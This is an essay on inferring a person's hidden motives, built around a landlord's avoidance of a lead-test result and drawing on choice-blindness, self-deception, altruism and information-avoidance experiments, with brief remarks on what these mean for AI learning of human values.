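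In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that people have no store of hidden motives. In his view, the brain improvises reasons and preferences as needed, and keeps them fairly consistent by drawing on what it has improvised before. If he is right, there may be no answer to why Ruth left the link closed in March until somebody asks her, and her answer may be an invention. His main evidence includes a series of experiments on what people say about choices they never made.

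### Explaining choices that nobody made

The experiments continue research on how little people know about their own reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a classic study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position, and they talked about supposed differences between the stockings.

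That study could show only that shoppers as a group were misreporting their reasons, since any one of them might have picked the rightmost pair for a reason other than its position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect misreporting by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

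Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even counting what they reported afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that a person who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to have supported it. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes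 earlier. People with stronger views corrected more reversals, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers they had placed at either end of the scale.

Companies that train chatbots ask people to compare pairs of answers, and Wu found choice blindness in this kind of comparison too. Wu swapped four choices made by each of fifty participants, who failed to detect 91% of the swaps, though they couldn't compare the substituted answer with the one they had chosen. A company that treats such choices as a record of what people value would be relying on preferences whose reversal most people don't notice.

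### What choice blindness fails to show

People who don't mention a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerised versions of the choice-blindness experiment with 64 people, then asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time when the pictures were colour photographs, and 29% when they were black-and-white faces. Some of that 29% were probably guesses, since participants also picked 9% of the unswapped pairs. Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, people had noticed about two thirds of the unreported swaps. Participants' pupils also widened when they saw swapped pictures, whether or not they said anything.

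Many of these people thought they had pressed the wrong key or the swap was part of the experiment. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap in the first experiment, eight admitted making up reasons for the picture on the screen. So a made-up reason doesn't show that someone has lost track of what they wanted.

This criticism applies less clearly to the original card trick, where participants could not blame the swap on pressing the wrong key. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation. Hall and colleagues point out that correcting a questionnaire is easy, and that people seemed genuinely surprised when they learned what had happened. Grassi and colleagues reply that accusing an experimenter of a trick is awkward, and that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Some choice blindness is probably real, but the rate of unreported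 swaps overstates how common it is.

Chater's conclusion wouldn't follow even if every participant had been completely fooled. Someone who can't remember which of two similar faces she preferred may still have had a reason when she chose. Some of the explanations that Johansson and colleagues collected fit only the face the participant had really picked, such as praise for a smile when the photograph they were holding was solemn. The stocking results even count against the idea that there is no fact to find. Something about a pair's position affected the shoppers' choices, and although no shopper could report it, investigators could confirm it by moving the stockings around.

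The choices were also mostly trivial. Grassi and colleagues mention another experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. A landlord deciding whether to find out what her children drank for fifteen years has more at stake than someone choosing between strangers' faces. The experiments still show that people can sincerely explain, in detail, a choice they never made, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to learn motives by asking.

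### Self-deception and sincere reports

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, ignores her teacher's emails and rushes off when he tries to talk to her. If Ruth deceives herself, she may resemble Ellen. She tells everyone that the water is fine, so there's no point in opening the link, and she means it.

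On intentional accounts, Ruth deceives herself on purpose. But a plan to fool oneself shouldn't work on someone who knows about it. Davidson responds by proposing a boundary in the mind that keeps conflicting attitudes apart. Others spread the process over time, so that the person has forgotten the plan by the time it succeeds. José Luis Bermúdez thinks that Ruth needn't believe the water is bad at first, as long as she intends to make herself believe that it's fine and wouldn't have believed it otherwise. On any of these accounts, the reason she gives is a product of the plan, and her real motive is whatever she wanted the comfortable belief for, perhaps keeping her money with a clear conscience.

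On non-intentional accounts, such as Alfred Mele's, people deceive themselves without planning to. What they want affects how much evidence they demand, because some mistakes would be worse for them than others. Ruth herself would lose little by wrongly believing that the water is clean, but she might spend months' rent for nothing if she wrongly believed it was full of lead. She therefore needs a lot of evidence before she'll believe in the lead, and she treats her tenant's remark about a metallic taste as fussiness. She doesn't open the link because she thinks she already knows the answer.

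On this account, the question of Ruth's real motive has two answers. She acted on the consideration that the water is fine, which looks like indifference, but she believed it because of the money. If her grandson moved into the flat, being wrong about the water would matter much more to her, and on Mele's account she would start to doubt and probably check. Someone who was well informed about the pipes would have no reason to change her mind. This counterfactual is good evidence that Ruth's belief depends on what she wants. It is weaker evidence about whether she planned to form that belief, since she might also abandon a plan to stay comfortable when her grandson arrived.

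Ruth's sincerity doesn't settle the matter on either account, because a person can sincerely give a belief as her reason even though she holds it only for the sake of something else. Some philosophers doubt that she has the belief at all. Robert Audi thinks that self-deceivers sincerely *say* the comfortable thing while unconsciously believing the opposite. Eric Funkhouser suggests that they wrongly believe that they believe it. Funkhouser and others also think that in some cases there is no definite fact about what the person believes. If so, there may be no definite fact about her motive either. That indeterminacy would come from her own divided behaviour, not from a general argument about interpretation.

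This limits how much a value learner can gain from detecting lies. The essay *Using lying to detect human values* proposes training an AI to recognise when people lie about facts, then using it on what they say about their values. It might work on a landlord who knows she is protecting her money. But people who claim values they plainly don't act on usually believe what they are saying, as a commenter on the essay observes, so a lie detector would not flag Ruth.

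### What the objections leave standing

The super-super-spartans, the lookup table and the motive in reserve are objections only to the strong version. The modest version concerns only how people learn about motives, and a method can be useful even if it fails on the imaginary super-super-spartans and occasionally misses a motive that was only in reserve. The debate about moral worth doesn't undermine the modest version either, since Markovits can treat what someone would have done as evidence of their reasons.

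Dispositions that vanish when tested are a problem for both versions. For the modest version the problem is practical, because Ruth's response to a test may be better evidence about the test than about March. Indeterminacy is a worse problem for the modest version than for the strong one, at least if the modest version assumes that there is always something behind the behaviour to discover. Someone who holds the strong version can accept that Ruth has no further motive to find if the whole pattern fits two descriptions equally well.

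## What an intervention must do to isolate one motive

Suppose that in October the city writes to Ruth offering to pay for any new pipes, and she opens her result that evening. The letter may have reminded her to look, or made her think the city was worried about lead. Her response doesn't show that money mattered unless the letter changed nothing else that could have made her open the result.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward lists four conditions a change must meet to count as an intervention on one cause of an effect. In Ruth's case, the cause is that she gains by not knowing, and the effect is that she leaves the link closed.

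1. The letter alone must determine whether she gains, overriding whatever determined it before. This fails if she doesn't believe the offer.
2. The letter must not affect her behaviour by a route that bypasses the gain. Woodward's example is a useless drug that helps patients recover because being treated has a placebo effect.
3. Whatever led the city to write must not affect her behaviour by another route. If officials write first to landlords who have already phoned with questions, those landlords will open more results whatever the letter says.
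4. The letter must leave the other causes of her behaviour as they were, including her dread and her attention.

The city could meet the third condition by drawing lots to decide who gets a letter. The second and fourth are harder to meet because a letter making the offer also reminds landlords of their results. The usual remedy is to send another group a letter that gives the reminder without the offer. Say 20% of landlords open their results without a letter, 35% after the reminder alone and 50% after the letter with the offer. The reminder then accounts for 15 of the 30 percentage points gained, and the offer for the other 15.

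A plain letter can't correct for everything, because the offer may suggest that lead is common. Some landlords would then open their results because the city will pay, while others would become too frightened to look. If the two groups were the same size, the number of landlords opening their results wouldn't change, and the city would wrongly conclude that money made no difference.

An isolating intervention switches one motive's *influence* on or off, leaves the other motives alone and doesn't affect the behaviour in any other way. The offer therefore doesn't have to remove Ruth's concern for her image, as long as her image isn't at stake in her choice.

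### Taking Elaine's place

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades trying to isolate a motive in this way. People who feel empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. They may want the other person to be better off, or they may want to end their own distress at watching, and the help looks the same either way. Batson's idea was to let people end their distress by leaving. Those who want relief should then often leave, but those who want the victim's suffering to stop still have to help.

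The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes one of his experiments, from 1981. Students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The broadcast was a recording, and Elaine was an actor. She appeared to be suffering and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take her place.

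Batson's team varied two things. They told some students that if they refused they could go, and others that they would have to watch eight more rounds. They also showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own, to encourage empathy, or very different. These are the numbers who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
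|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike them (low empathy) | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine like them (high empathy) | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The top row shows that the offer of escape worked, because most low-empathy students stopped helping once they could leave. If the high-empathy students had also been helping to relieve their own distress, most of them should have stopped too, but nearly all still helped. With only eleven people in each cell, a fall of about 20 percentage points in the high-empathy group is still possible, but a fall as large as the one in the top row is unlikely.

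The pattern changed in one of the six experiments of this kind that Batson's team ran. When they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even high-empathy students tended to leave if they could. Batson had expected this, since a person can care about Elaine but care more about avoiding severe pain. That explanation is reasonable, but if high stakes can override the motive, a failure to help no longer counts against it. This makes the motive hard to disprove, so the mild shocks were a better test.

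The most serious objection is that walking out of the room may not end the distress. Someone who felt close to the victim may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving, even if others would soon forget her. Leaving might therefore have offered the high-empathy students no relief, and both hypotheses would predict that they'd stay and help. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, tested this by varying how easy people thought it would be to put the victim out of their minds. Even when people expected to forget her easily, those who felt more empathy helped more, which is good evidence against the objection.

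Another objection is that the questionnaire may have changed more than empathy. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help those they feel at one with, so that helping them is partly helping oneself. They measured this feeling with overlapping circles and by asking how readily people would use the word "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that these scales don't show that anyone mistakes another person for themselves. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is being selfish because she is the same person as the future pensioner, whereas nobody thinks they are literally Elaine. But even without that mistake, the questionnaire fails Woodward's fourth condition if similarity produces both empathy and a feeling of closeness. Batson's team ran two further experiments to address problems in Cialdini's methods, and in those empathy did affect helping.

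The students might also have helped Elaine because they thought one ought to help in such cases. That norm applies even to people who are free to leave, so the experiment can't separate it from concern for Elaine. A preregistered online study of 680 people confirmed in 2018 that empathy and helping go together, but this didn't settle the question, because Batson and his critics already agreed on that and disagree about the reason.

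### Four motives and six tests

Batson compared two motives at a time. Ruth has at least four, and an observer might try six changes on her:

- **City pays.** Ruth no longer saves money by not knowing.
- **Forced choice.** Before she can use the city's website, she has to tick "show me my result" or "don't show me".
- **Small payment.** The city gives her £5 for opening the link.
- **Offered afterwards.** She first makes a binding decision about the pipes, and then the city offers her the result.
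- **Result useless.** The tenant has left, and the building is about to be demolished.
- **No bad news.** The city announces that no flat in the building has ever had a dangerous amount of lead, so only the exact figure is unknown.

We assume that Ruth has only one of the four motives, and that the forced choice is the only change that draws her attention to a link she had overlooked. We also assume that if she has been avoiding the result out of image concern or dread, she is curious enough to open it once she has no reason to avoid it, but that £5 wouldn't change her mind. A question mark means the motive doesn't determine what she would do.

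| Motive | City pays | Forced choice | Small payment | Offered afterwards | Result useless | No bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image concern | Opens | ? | Closed | ? | ? | Opens |
| Dread | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Opens |
| Inattention | Closed | Opens | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Indifference | ? | ? | Opens | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Three of the question marks are for image concern. Ticking "don't show me" is harder to excuse than ignoring an email, so a forced choice might shame Ruth into looking, or she might tick it anyway. After a binding decision, knowing the result can't cost her anything, but she could still learn that she had let a child drink lead. She may look if she mainly cares what others think of her, but may avoid looking if she cares what she thinks of herself. Her choice is uncertain for the same reason when the building is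 about to be demolished.

The other two involve indifference. When the city pays, a callous Ruth still has no reason to look, and neither does the kind Ruth who has booked a plumber. But a Ruth who cares a little about her tenant, though not enough to spend several months' rent, was indifferent only because of the price, so she would now open the link. With the forced choice, an indifferent Ruth might tick either box.

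Making the result useless is a poor test for Ruth, because it removes a reason to look and she already wasn't looking. It would be more informative for a landlord who reads every result, since it could show whether she reads them in order to act on them.

### How many tests are enough

A set of tests can separate two motives only if their rows differ in at least one of the columns for those tests. A question mark doesn't count as a difference, because it could turn out to match the other row.

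A yes-or-no test has two possible results, so *n* tests have 2ⁿ possible combinations of results. Each motive has to predict a different combination, so *n* tests can separate at most 2ⁿ motives. Four motives therefore need at least two tests. If Ruth could have any one or more of the four motives, there would be 15 possibilities, and separating them would take at least four tests.

No fixed pair of tests in this table can tell all the motives apart. Only the test where the city pays definitely separates image concern from dread, and only the small payment definitely separates inattention from indifference, so any complete set must include both. But people motivated by dread and people who are inattentive are both predicted to leave the link closed in those two tests. Adding either the forced choice or the removal of bad news separates dread from inattention, so the smallest fixed set has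 three tests.

An observer who can choose the second test after seeing the first result needs only two tests, because each motive leads to a different pair of results. The first test removes the chance of bad news. If Ruth then opens the link, her motive was image concern or dread, and in the second test the city offers to pay. If she leaves it closed, she was inattentive or indifferent, and the second test is the small payment.

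The two tests can't use the same result, though, because Ruth will already know it by the second test. If she gets one result a year, the second test has to wait a year, and her motive may have changed by then. The order also matters, since news that her building has always been safe would change how she reads every later email from the city.

Mixed motives are harder to isolate. If Ruth felt both dread and image concern, and each was strong enough to stop her, she would respond to all six tests as she would from dread alone. To detect the image concern, an observer would have to make the news painless while still leaving her to pay for the pipes.

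### When people are unpredictable

Real people don't follow a table exactly. Suppose Ruth does the opposite of what her motive predicts one time in five. The two-step procedure then identifies her motive correctly 64% of the time, because both tests have to give the correct result (0.8 × 0.8). Running each test three times and taking the majority raises this to 80%. To reach 99%, an observer would have to run each test fifteen times, which would take thirty years at one result a year.

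Extra columns can protect against mistakes if the rows differ in enough of them. A fixed set of tests can identify the motive despite one wrong result only if every two rows differ in at least three columns. Image concern and dread definitely differ in only one column, so the only protection is to repeat that test.

Repeating a biased test also doesn't help. If the city's offer frightens landlords by suggesting that lead is common, it will frighten them every time, and fifteen offers will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

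### Where an intervention acts

Tests that change different things tend to fail in different ways. The city's offer and the £5 change Ruth's incentives. An experimenter can set incentives precisely, but people also draw conclusions from being offered money. A landlord might suspect that anyone who pays her to read a message expects her to dislike it.

The forced choice changes only how the city presents the link, which costs the city little and doesn't change the stakes. But it both draws Ruth's attention to the link and removes part of her excuse for not looking, so if she looks, the observer can't tell whether she was inattentive or concerned for her image.

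Announcing that the building is safe changes Ruth's beliefs, and it works only if she trusts the city. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports experiments from the same debate as Batson's that used beliefs to test a motive for *seeking* information. Participants read about a person in need and could then choose to get an update. Before choosing, they learned that the person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of doing better. Participants who wanted to share in the person's happiness should have been more eager for an update when good news was more likely. The results didn't follow that pattern. The same design would work for testing dread, since Ruth should become more willing to open the link as the chance of bad news falls if dread is what stops her.

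Being observed can also change behaviour, and Batson's team tested whether people help for fear of being judged. Participants read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student, and could volunteer to spend time with her. To remove the fear of judgement in one condition, the experimenters used sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires, and said that Janet would never learn that anyone had turned her down. In the other condition, both Janet and the experimenter would know what the participant had decided. Participants asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more help than the rest in both conditions, which counts against fear of judgement as the explanation. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many people believe in an all-knowing God who punishes selfishness, and sealed envelopes can't hide a decision from such a God.

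### A drug that changes interest in bad news

None of these interventions can directly make bad news hurt less, but a drug might. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020) gave people either a placebo or 150 mg of L-DOPA, which increases the activity of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in seeking rewards. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who got which. The analysis covered 232 people, 116 in each group.

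Participants invested in a simulated stock market for 200 rounds. In each round they saw whether the market had risen or fallen, which gave them a rough idea of how their own shares had done. They could then offer up to 99p either to see the exact value of their shares or to avoid seeing it. The more they offered, the more likely they were to get the outcome they chose. Knowing the value was useless, because they couldn't change their investments.

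L-DOPA didn't make people more interested in information overall. Both groups paid to know in about 72 rounds and paid to remain ignorant in about 28. But the placebo group valued the information 1.85p more when the market had risen than when it had fallen, and in the L-DOPA group that difference was only 0.35p, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference shrank because people on L-DOPA would pay more to see their losses the further the market fell, whereas the placebo group's offers hardly varied with the size of the fall. The evidence that the drug reduced the preference for good news is modest (*p* = 0.032).

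Vellani and colleagues suggest that L-DOPA may make people expect bad news to feel less unpleasant. If so, the drug would act on something very like dread. It didn't change people's reported mood or alertness, or how much they expected to have lost, which rules out some other explanations. But the experimenters didn't ask how bad participants expected the news to feel. The drug could have produced the same results by making large losses more interesting without making them less painful to hear about. Since both groups paid to avoid information equally often, the study doesn't show that L-DOPA stops people from avoiding it.

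Earlier research also suggests that L-DOPA has more than one effect. *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans* (Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2012) found that people on the drug revised their beliefs less after learning that an unpleasant event was likelier than they had thought. This effect doesn't explain the stock-market result, because the stock-market task involved no learning. But it would complicate a test on Ruth, because L-DOPA might lead her to open the link by making bad news less convincing to her.

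The same dose can also affect people differently. *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making* describes a trial in which 87 adults took 150 mg of L-DOPA. The drug had no overall effect on impulsive choice, but it made the more impulsive participants less willing to gamble for gains and had other effects on lighter participants. So even if it were acceptable to drug Ruth to find out why she hadn't opened an email, her response would be hard to interpret without knowing how the drug affected her.

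## Experiments that separate motives for avoiding information

An experimenter can remove image concern by changing who gets the money. Exley and Kessler (2023) did this in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* with the wiggle-room task, where option A pays the chooser slightly more but may harm another participant. In their control version, a third participant receives the chooser's payoff. The screens, the hidden facts and the possible conflict between two people's payoffs stay the same, but the chooser earns nothing from either option and so has no selfish act to excuse. Choosers who want to seem fair can look at the hidden facts and pick the fair option without losing money.

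In Study 1, 67% of choosers avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 54% did when it wasn't. Exley and Kessler attribute the 13-point difference to image concern. That is 19% of the avoidance when choosers' own money was at stake, which leaves 81% for other causes.

### Why known selfishness is a poor benchmark

Earlier researchers often compared the share of people who avoid the information with the share who act selfishly when they have it. In Study 1, 33% of informed choosers took the extra money at the other person's expense. People who would choose this way have no use for the information, so it seemed that the remaining 34 percentage points of avoidance, about half of the total, must come from image concern.

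This subtraction can both miss people who are protecting their image and count people who aren't. It misses those who would take the money anyway but prefer not to know because they would feel worse taking it knowingly. Others would share if they knew, but don't look because they are hurried or confused. The subtraction counts them as protecting their image, though a clear conscience may be only a welcome side effect of not looking.

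The table compares the two methods. Choosers received $6 or $5 in Studies 4 and 6, and a tenth of that in the others. Participants in Study 4 were students at the University of Pennsylvania, and those in the rest were workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

| Study | Avoided, own money at stake | Avoided, control | Share due to image concern | Share by the older method |
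|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 | 62% | 41% | 34% | not measured |
| 5 | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 | 73% | 52% | 29% | 55% |

An earlier version of the paper, Exley and Kessler (2021), covered the first four studies, with 4,626 participants, and reported a range of 19% to 34%. The last two studies brought the total to 6,421 participants and lowered the bottom of the range to 14%. The difference in Study 5 is only weak evidence on its own (*p* < 0.10). Exley and Kessler advise against relying on the exact percentages. They emphasise that image concern plays some role, but a smaller one than the older method implied.

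### People who ignored their own money

To find out what else keeps people from looking, Exley and Kessler made option A pay the same as option B to everyone except the other participant. This removed the conflict between the two payoffs, and neither payoff table was better news than the other. Avoidance in the control version fell from 55% to 43% in Study 2 and from 52% to 45% in Study 3. Nearly half of participants still didn't look, but the drop suggests that some people dislike weighing one person's interests against another's, or learning that they are in the worse of two situations.

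Changing the screen had a larger effect. Normally, choosers see three buttons, and two of them pick an option without looking, so someone clicking at random has a two-in-three chance of avoiding the information. When Exley and Kessler made people choose whether to look before picking an option, avoidance fell from 47% to 25% among choosers with a payoff of their own and from 45% to 20% in the control. Image concern can't explain these falls, because the payoffs didn't conflict.

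The clearest evidence of inattention comes from a condition in Study 5 in which the chooser received *both* payoffs. Looking at the payoffs and taking the better option earned $1.05 on average, compared with 90 cents for choosing A without looking. No other person was involved, so nobody needed an excuse, but 55% still didn't look. If everyone who looked took the better option, the choice data imply that the rest picked A and B about equally often, as if at random, although A paid ten cents more on average. These people had passed a test of the rules. When Exley and Kessler showed participants the payoffs in the cases where A was better for both people, 97% chose A, so most can use the information when they see it.

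### Whether the control removes only image concern

People might care less about the whole task in a control version that pays the chooser nothing. Exley and Kessler checked this using the payoffs without conflict, where image concern can't be a reason to avoid looking. In Study 2, avoidance was 44% when choosers had a payoff of their own and 43% when they didn't. In Study 3, it was 47% and 45%. Removing the chooser's payoff therefore doesn't seem to give people a new reason not to look.

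They also model the choice formally. Learning the facts has some value *m* to a person apart from image, and costs *k* in effort. When the person could act selfishly, ignorance also protects their image, which is worth μ. They look if *m* is greater than *k* + μ in the standard version, and if *m* is greater than *k* in the control. If *F*(*x*) is the proportion of people whose *m* is below *x*, the difference in avoidance between the two versions is

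*F*(*k* + μ) − *F*(*k*),

which is the proportion who would look if it weren't for their image. If people pay less attention when they have no money at stake, this comparison is slightly off. But comparing the standard version with the one where choosers receive both payoffs is then off in the opposite direction, so the two comparisons bracket the truth. In Study 5 they give 14% and 15%.

Indifference that depends on the price remains a problem. In Study 1, 33% of fully informed choosers picked A over sharing when they got the extra money themselves, but only 19% did when a third person got it. So about 14% of people would keep ten cents at someone else's expense but wouldn't give it to a stranger on the same terms. The corresponding figures for Studies 2 and 3 are 20% and 15%. These people have no use for the information in the standard version but do in the control, so they may start looking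 at it there for reasons unrelated to image. If they never looked in the standard version, and about half of them still failed to look in the control through inattention, they would account for about half of the drop in avoidance in each study.

Exley and Kessler argue that if the value of the information differs between versions, comparing with the control can only understate image concern. For this group, however, the comparison would overstate it. The condition where choosers receive both payoffs doesn't help, because it also gives selfish people a reason to look. The 19% is therefore better treated as a rough upper estimate.

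The drop was also smaller in a study where the same people faced several versions. Tho Pesch and colleagues found that 22.5% avoided the information when dividing money between themselves and a charity, 20.4% when none of the money was theirs, and 13.5% when there was also no trade-off. By Exley and Kessler's method, image concern would account for about 9% of the avoidance. But the second version asked people to choose between fairness and efficiency, and some may have avoided the information because they disliked that choice.

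### How chosen ignorance can protect a self-image

It is strange that ignorance should work as an excuse when the person knows they chose it. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain how it could. In their model, people don't know exactly how altruistic they are and infer it from what they do, much as an observer would. A person's utility is

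*a*(θ*W* − *c*) − *kI* + μE[θ].

Here *a* is 1 if she shares and 0 if she doesn't, *c* is the cost to her of sharing, and *W* is how much sharing helps the other person, which may be zero. θ is her altruism, between 0 and 1. *I* is 1 if she looks, which has a cost *k*, and 0 if she doesn't. The last term is the level of altruism inferred from her behaviour, multiplied by μ, which is how much she cares about that inference. The model includes some purely selfish people, for whom θ and μ are both zero.

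Suppose a person can look for free to see whether sharing money would help someone. Sharing costs her 1, and there is an even chance that it would help. If it does, her satisfaction from helping is worth 0.63. Average altruism is 0.8 among people who look and share, 0 among people who knowingly keep the money, and 0.3 among people who never look. Her image is worth half the average altruism of the group whose behavior she matches.

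If she looks and finds that sharing would help, sharing is worth 0.63 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.03 and keeping the money is worth 0, so she shares. If she finds that it wouldn't help, she can keep the money without seeming selfish. People who keep it for this reason have an average altruism of about 0.5, so her image is worth 0.25. Looking is therefore worth about 0.14 on average. Staying ignorant is worth half of 0.3, or 0.15, so she doesn't look, even though she would have shared if someone had told her that sharing would help. Staying ignorant groups her with moderately altruistic people, whereas knowingly keeping the money would group her with purely selfish ones.

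The model predicts three patterns that earlier experiments had found. In sorting, people who choose to get the facts are more generous on average than people who are given them without a choice. In exculpation, a selfish act looks less bad if the person didn't know its consequences, even if they chose not to know. In evasion, people who would share if informed decline free information. The model also has an equilibrium in which ignorance looks so bad that people who care about their image always get the facts. It therefore explains how ignorance could work as an excuse but doesn't guarantee that it will.

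### Looking afterwards, and paying not to look

People might also avoid information because they are in a hurry, so Grossman and van der Weele tested predictions that rival theories don't share. Some students in California could reveal the other person's payoffs before choosing. Others first stated what they would do under each payoff table and could then find out which table applied. Someone who cares only about what people end up with has more reason to look *before* choosing, when the information can still improve the decision. But 54% of those who could look before choosing stayed ignorant, compared with only 26% of those who could look afterwards (*p* = 0.013). The model's explanation is that once people have stated a selfish choice, staying ignorant can't hide their selfishness from themselves.

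The result is also evidence against dread as the main motive, because someone who feared learning that they had harmed another person would have as much reason to avoid looking after choosing as before. It is weaker evidence against inattention. Exley and Kessler point out that changing when people decide whether to look also changes how the choice is presented and what the information is worth. Students who must state a choice for each table have to think about both, which might make a careless student curious about which one applied.

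Curiosity may also make the problem with Exley and Kessler's control smaller. Seventeen of the students chose A under both tables, so they had no use for the information, but only 29% of them declined to look. If people with no use for the information usually look anyway, price-dependent indifference explains less of the drop in the control, and image concern explains more. But seventeen students in a laboratory are weak evidence about online workers, who may be in more of a hurry.

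The second experiment, in Frankfurt, required everyone to click either "reveal" or "not reveal". When ignorance cost €0.50, 12% of students paid for it. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 28%. Haste or indifference can't easily explain paying to avoid free information. When both options were free, eleven students stayed ignorant. Three of them said they wanted to avoid a "bad conscience", and two others said they didn't want to have to be nice.

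Choosers were anonymous, and the other participants never learned whether a chooser had looked, so Grossman and van der Weele think at least part of the motive is self-image. Concern for what the experimenters thought may also have mattered, since three students who had knowingly taken the selfish option falsely reported that they hadn't known. Grossman and van der Weele also acknowledge that anticipated guilt or pity could make people avoid information. Someone who hates choosing between their own interests and another person's might also pay €0.50 to stay ignorant.

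### Defaults and hidden payoffs

In a 2014 experiment, Grossman varied what happened if people did nothing. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance was most common when it was the default, much less common when people had to choose actively, and rarest when the default was to reveal. They conclude that ignorance is a weaker excuse when someone has to ask for it. But an active choice also draws attention to the button, as the forced choice did for Ruth, and Exley and Kessler found that active choice had a large effect even where nobody needed an excuse.

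Exley and Kessler also required an active choice with the usual conflicting payoffs, and avoidance fell from 65% to 21%, no higher than the 25% they found without a conflict. The comparison is between two different groups of online workers, but it suggests that most people who want an excuse for selfishness won't click a button to say they don't want to know.

In *Information avoidance*, Momsen and Ohndorf (2023) separated motivated from unmotivated ignorance by varying which information was hidden. Participants chose between two options, each with a payment to themselves and a donation to a Red Cross fund for Covid-19. Depending on the treatment, they had to click to see their own payment, the donation, both or neither. A person who overlooks buttons should fail to reveal their own payment about as often as the donation, whereas one who wants an excuse to be selfish should avoid only the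 donation.

Some people avoided information in a way that served themselves, and some in a way that favoured the charity, for instance by leaving their own payment hidden. Avoiding information therefore isn't always a sign of selfishness. Republican voters tended towards self-serving avoidance and Democratic voters towards the charitable kind, but this is a correlation, since nobody can assign people a party at random.

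### What people who choose to look can tell us

In their meta-analysis, Vu and colleagues infer excuse-seeking from sorting, the seven-point difference in sharing between people who chose to look and people who were simply given the facts. About 55% of people share when told the facts, 60% choose to look, and about 62% of those who look share. If looking doesn't change anyone's generosity, then would-be sharers look about 68% of the time (0.62 × 0.60 / 0.55) and everyone else about 51% of the time. Generous people could look more often because selfish people have no use for the information, as the hypothetical group of 100 choosers showed.

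Excuse-seeking by would-be sharers, the group that matters most for evasion, even reduces the seven-point difference, because each of them who declines to look slightly lowers the average generosity of those who look. The difference could be zero in a population full of such people and large in one with no excuse-seekers, so the comparison can't show how much of the ignorance is excuse-seeking.

*Expressive voting versus information avoidance* applies similar reasoning to an experiment on climate change. People who chose to be informed were less selfish than people who got the facts automatically, which the paper treats as evidence that inattention isn't the main explanation. However, some people who stayed uninformed gave up money without knowing whether this would help, which suggests some inattention.

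### Telling people what others do

Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, tested whether people avoid information because they think others do. He asked 1,020 Americans to predict how many people had looked at the information in earlier versions of the wiggle-room task. He then told some of them that 10%, 30% or 70% had stayed ignorant, each a true figure from an earlier experiment. Those who heard 70% avoided the information 8 to 12 percentage points more often than those who heard the lower figures.

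All three messages reminded people about the button, so a reminder alone can't explain the difference. Image concern could explain it, because doing what most people do is easier to excuse. But people may also copy the majority because they assume it has a good reason. The message changed how socially acceptable participants thought it was to avoid looking, but not how acceptable they personally found it.

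Hua also looked for signs that people adjust their beliefs to suit themselves. Some participants knew from the start that they would be making the choice, and others learned this only after predicting what people choose. If people invent excuses in advance, those who knew should have predicted that more people would choose ignorance, but the two groups' predictions were nearly the same. This is evidence against one kind of self-deception in one setting, but not against image concern in general.

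Only 32% of participants who heard no figure stayed ignorant, compared with more than 60% in similar online experiments. Hua suggests that asking for a prediction may have made people think about what they ought to do. If so, asking about a motive can change the behaviour an experimenter wants to explain.

Norms don't always have this effect. In *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) let people choose to stay ignorant about a donation. Telling people about the norms made little difference, even though the norms strongly favoured looking. Many people would pay to stay ignorant, and Serra-Garcia and Szech compared this with choices that had no moral content, which helps to rule out a general dislike of information. Demand for ignorance changed by about 50% when incentives went from slightly negative to slightly positive, so much of the avoidance came from a preference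 weak enough for a little money to reverse.

### Medical tests and dread

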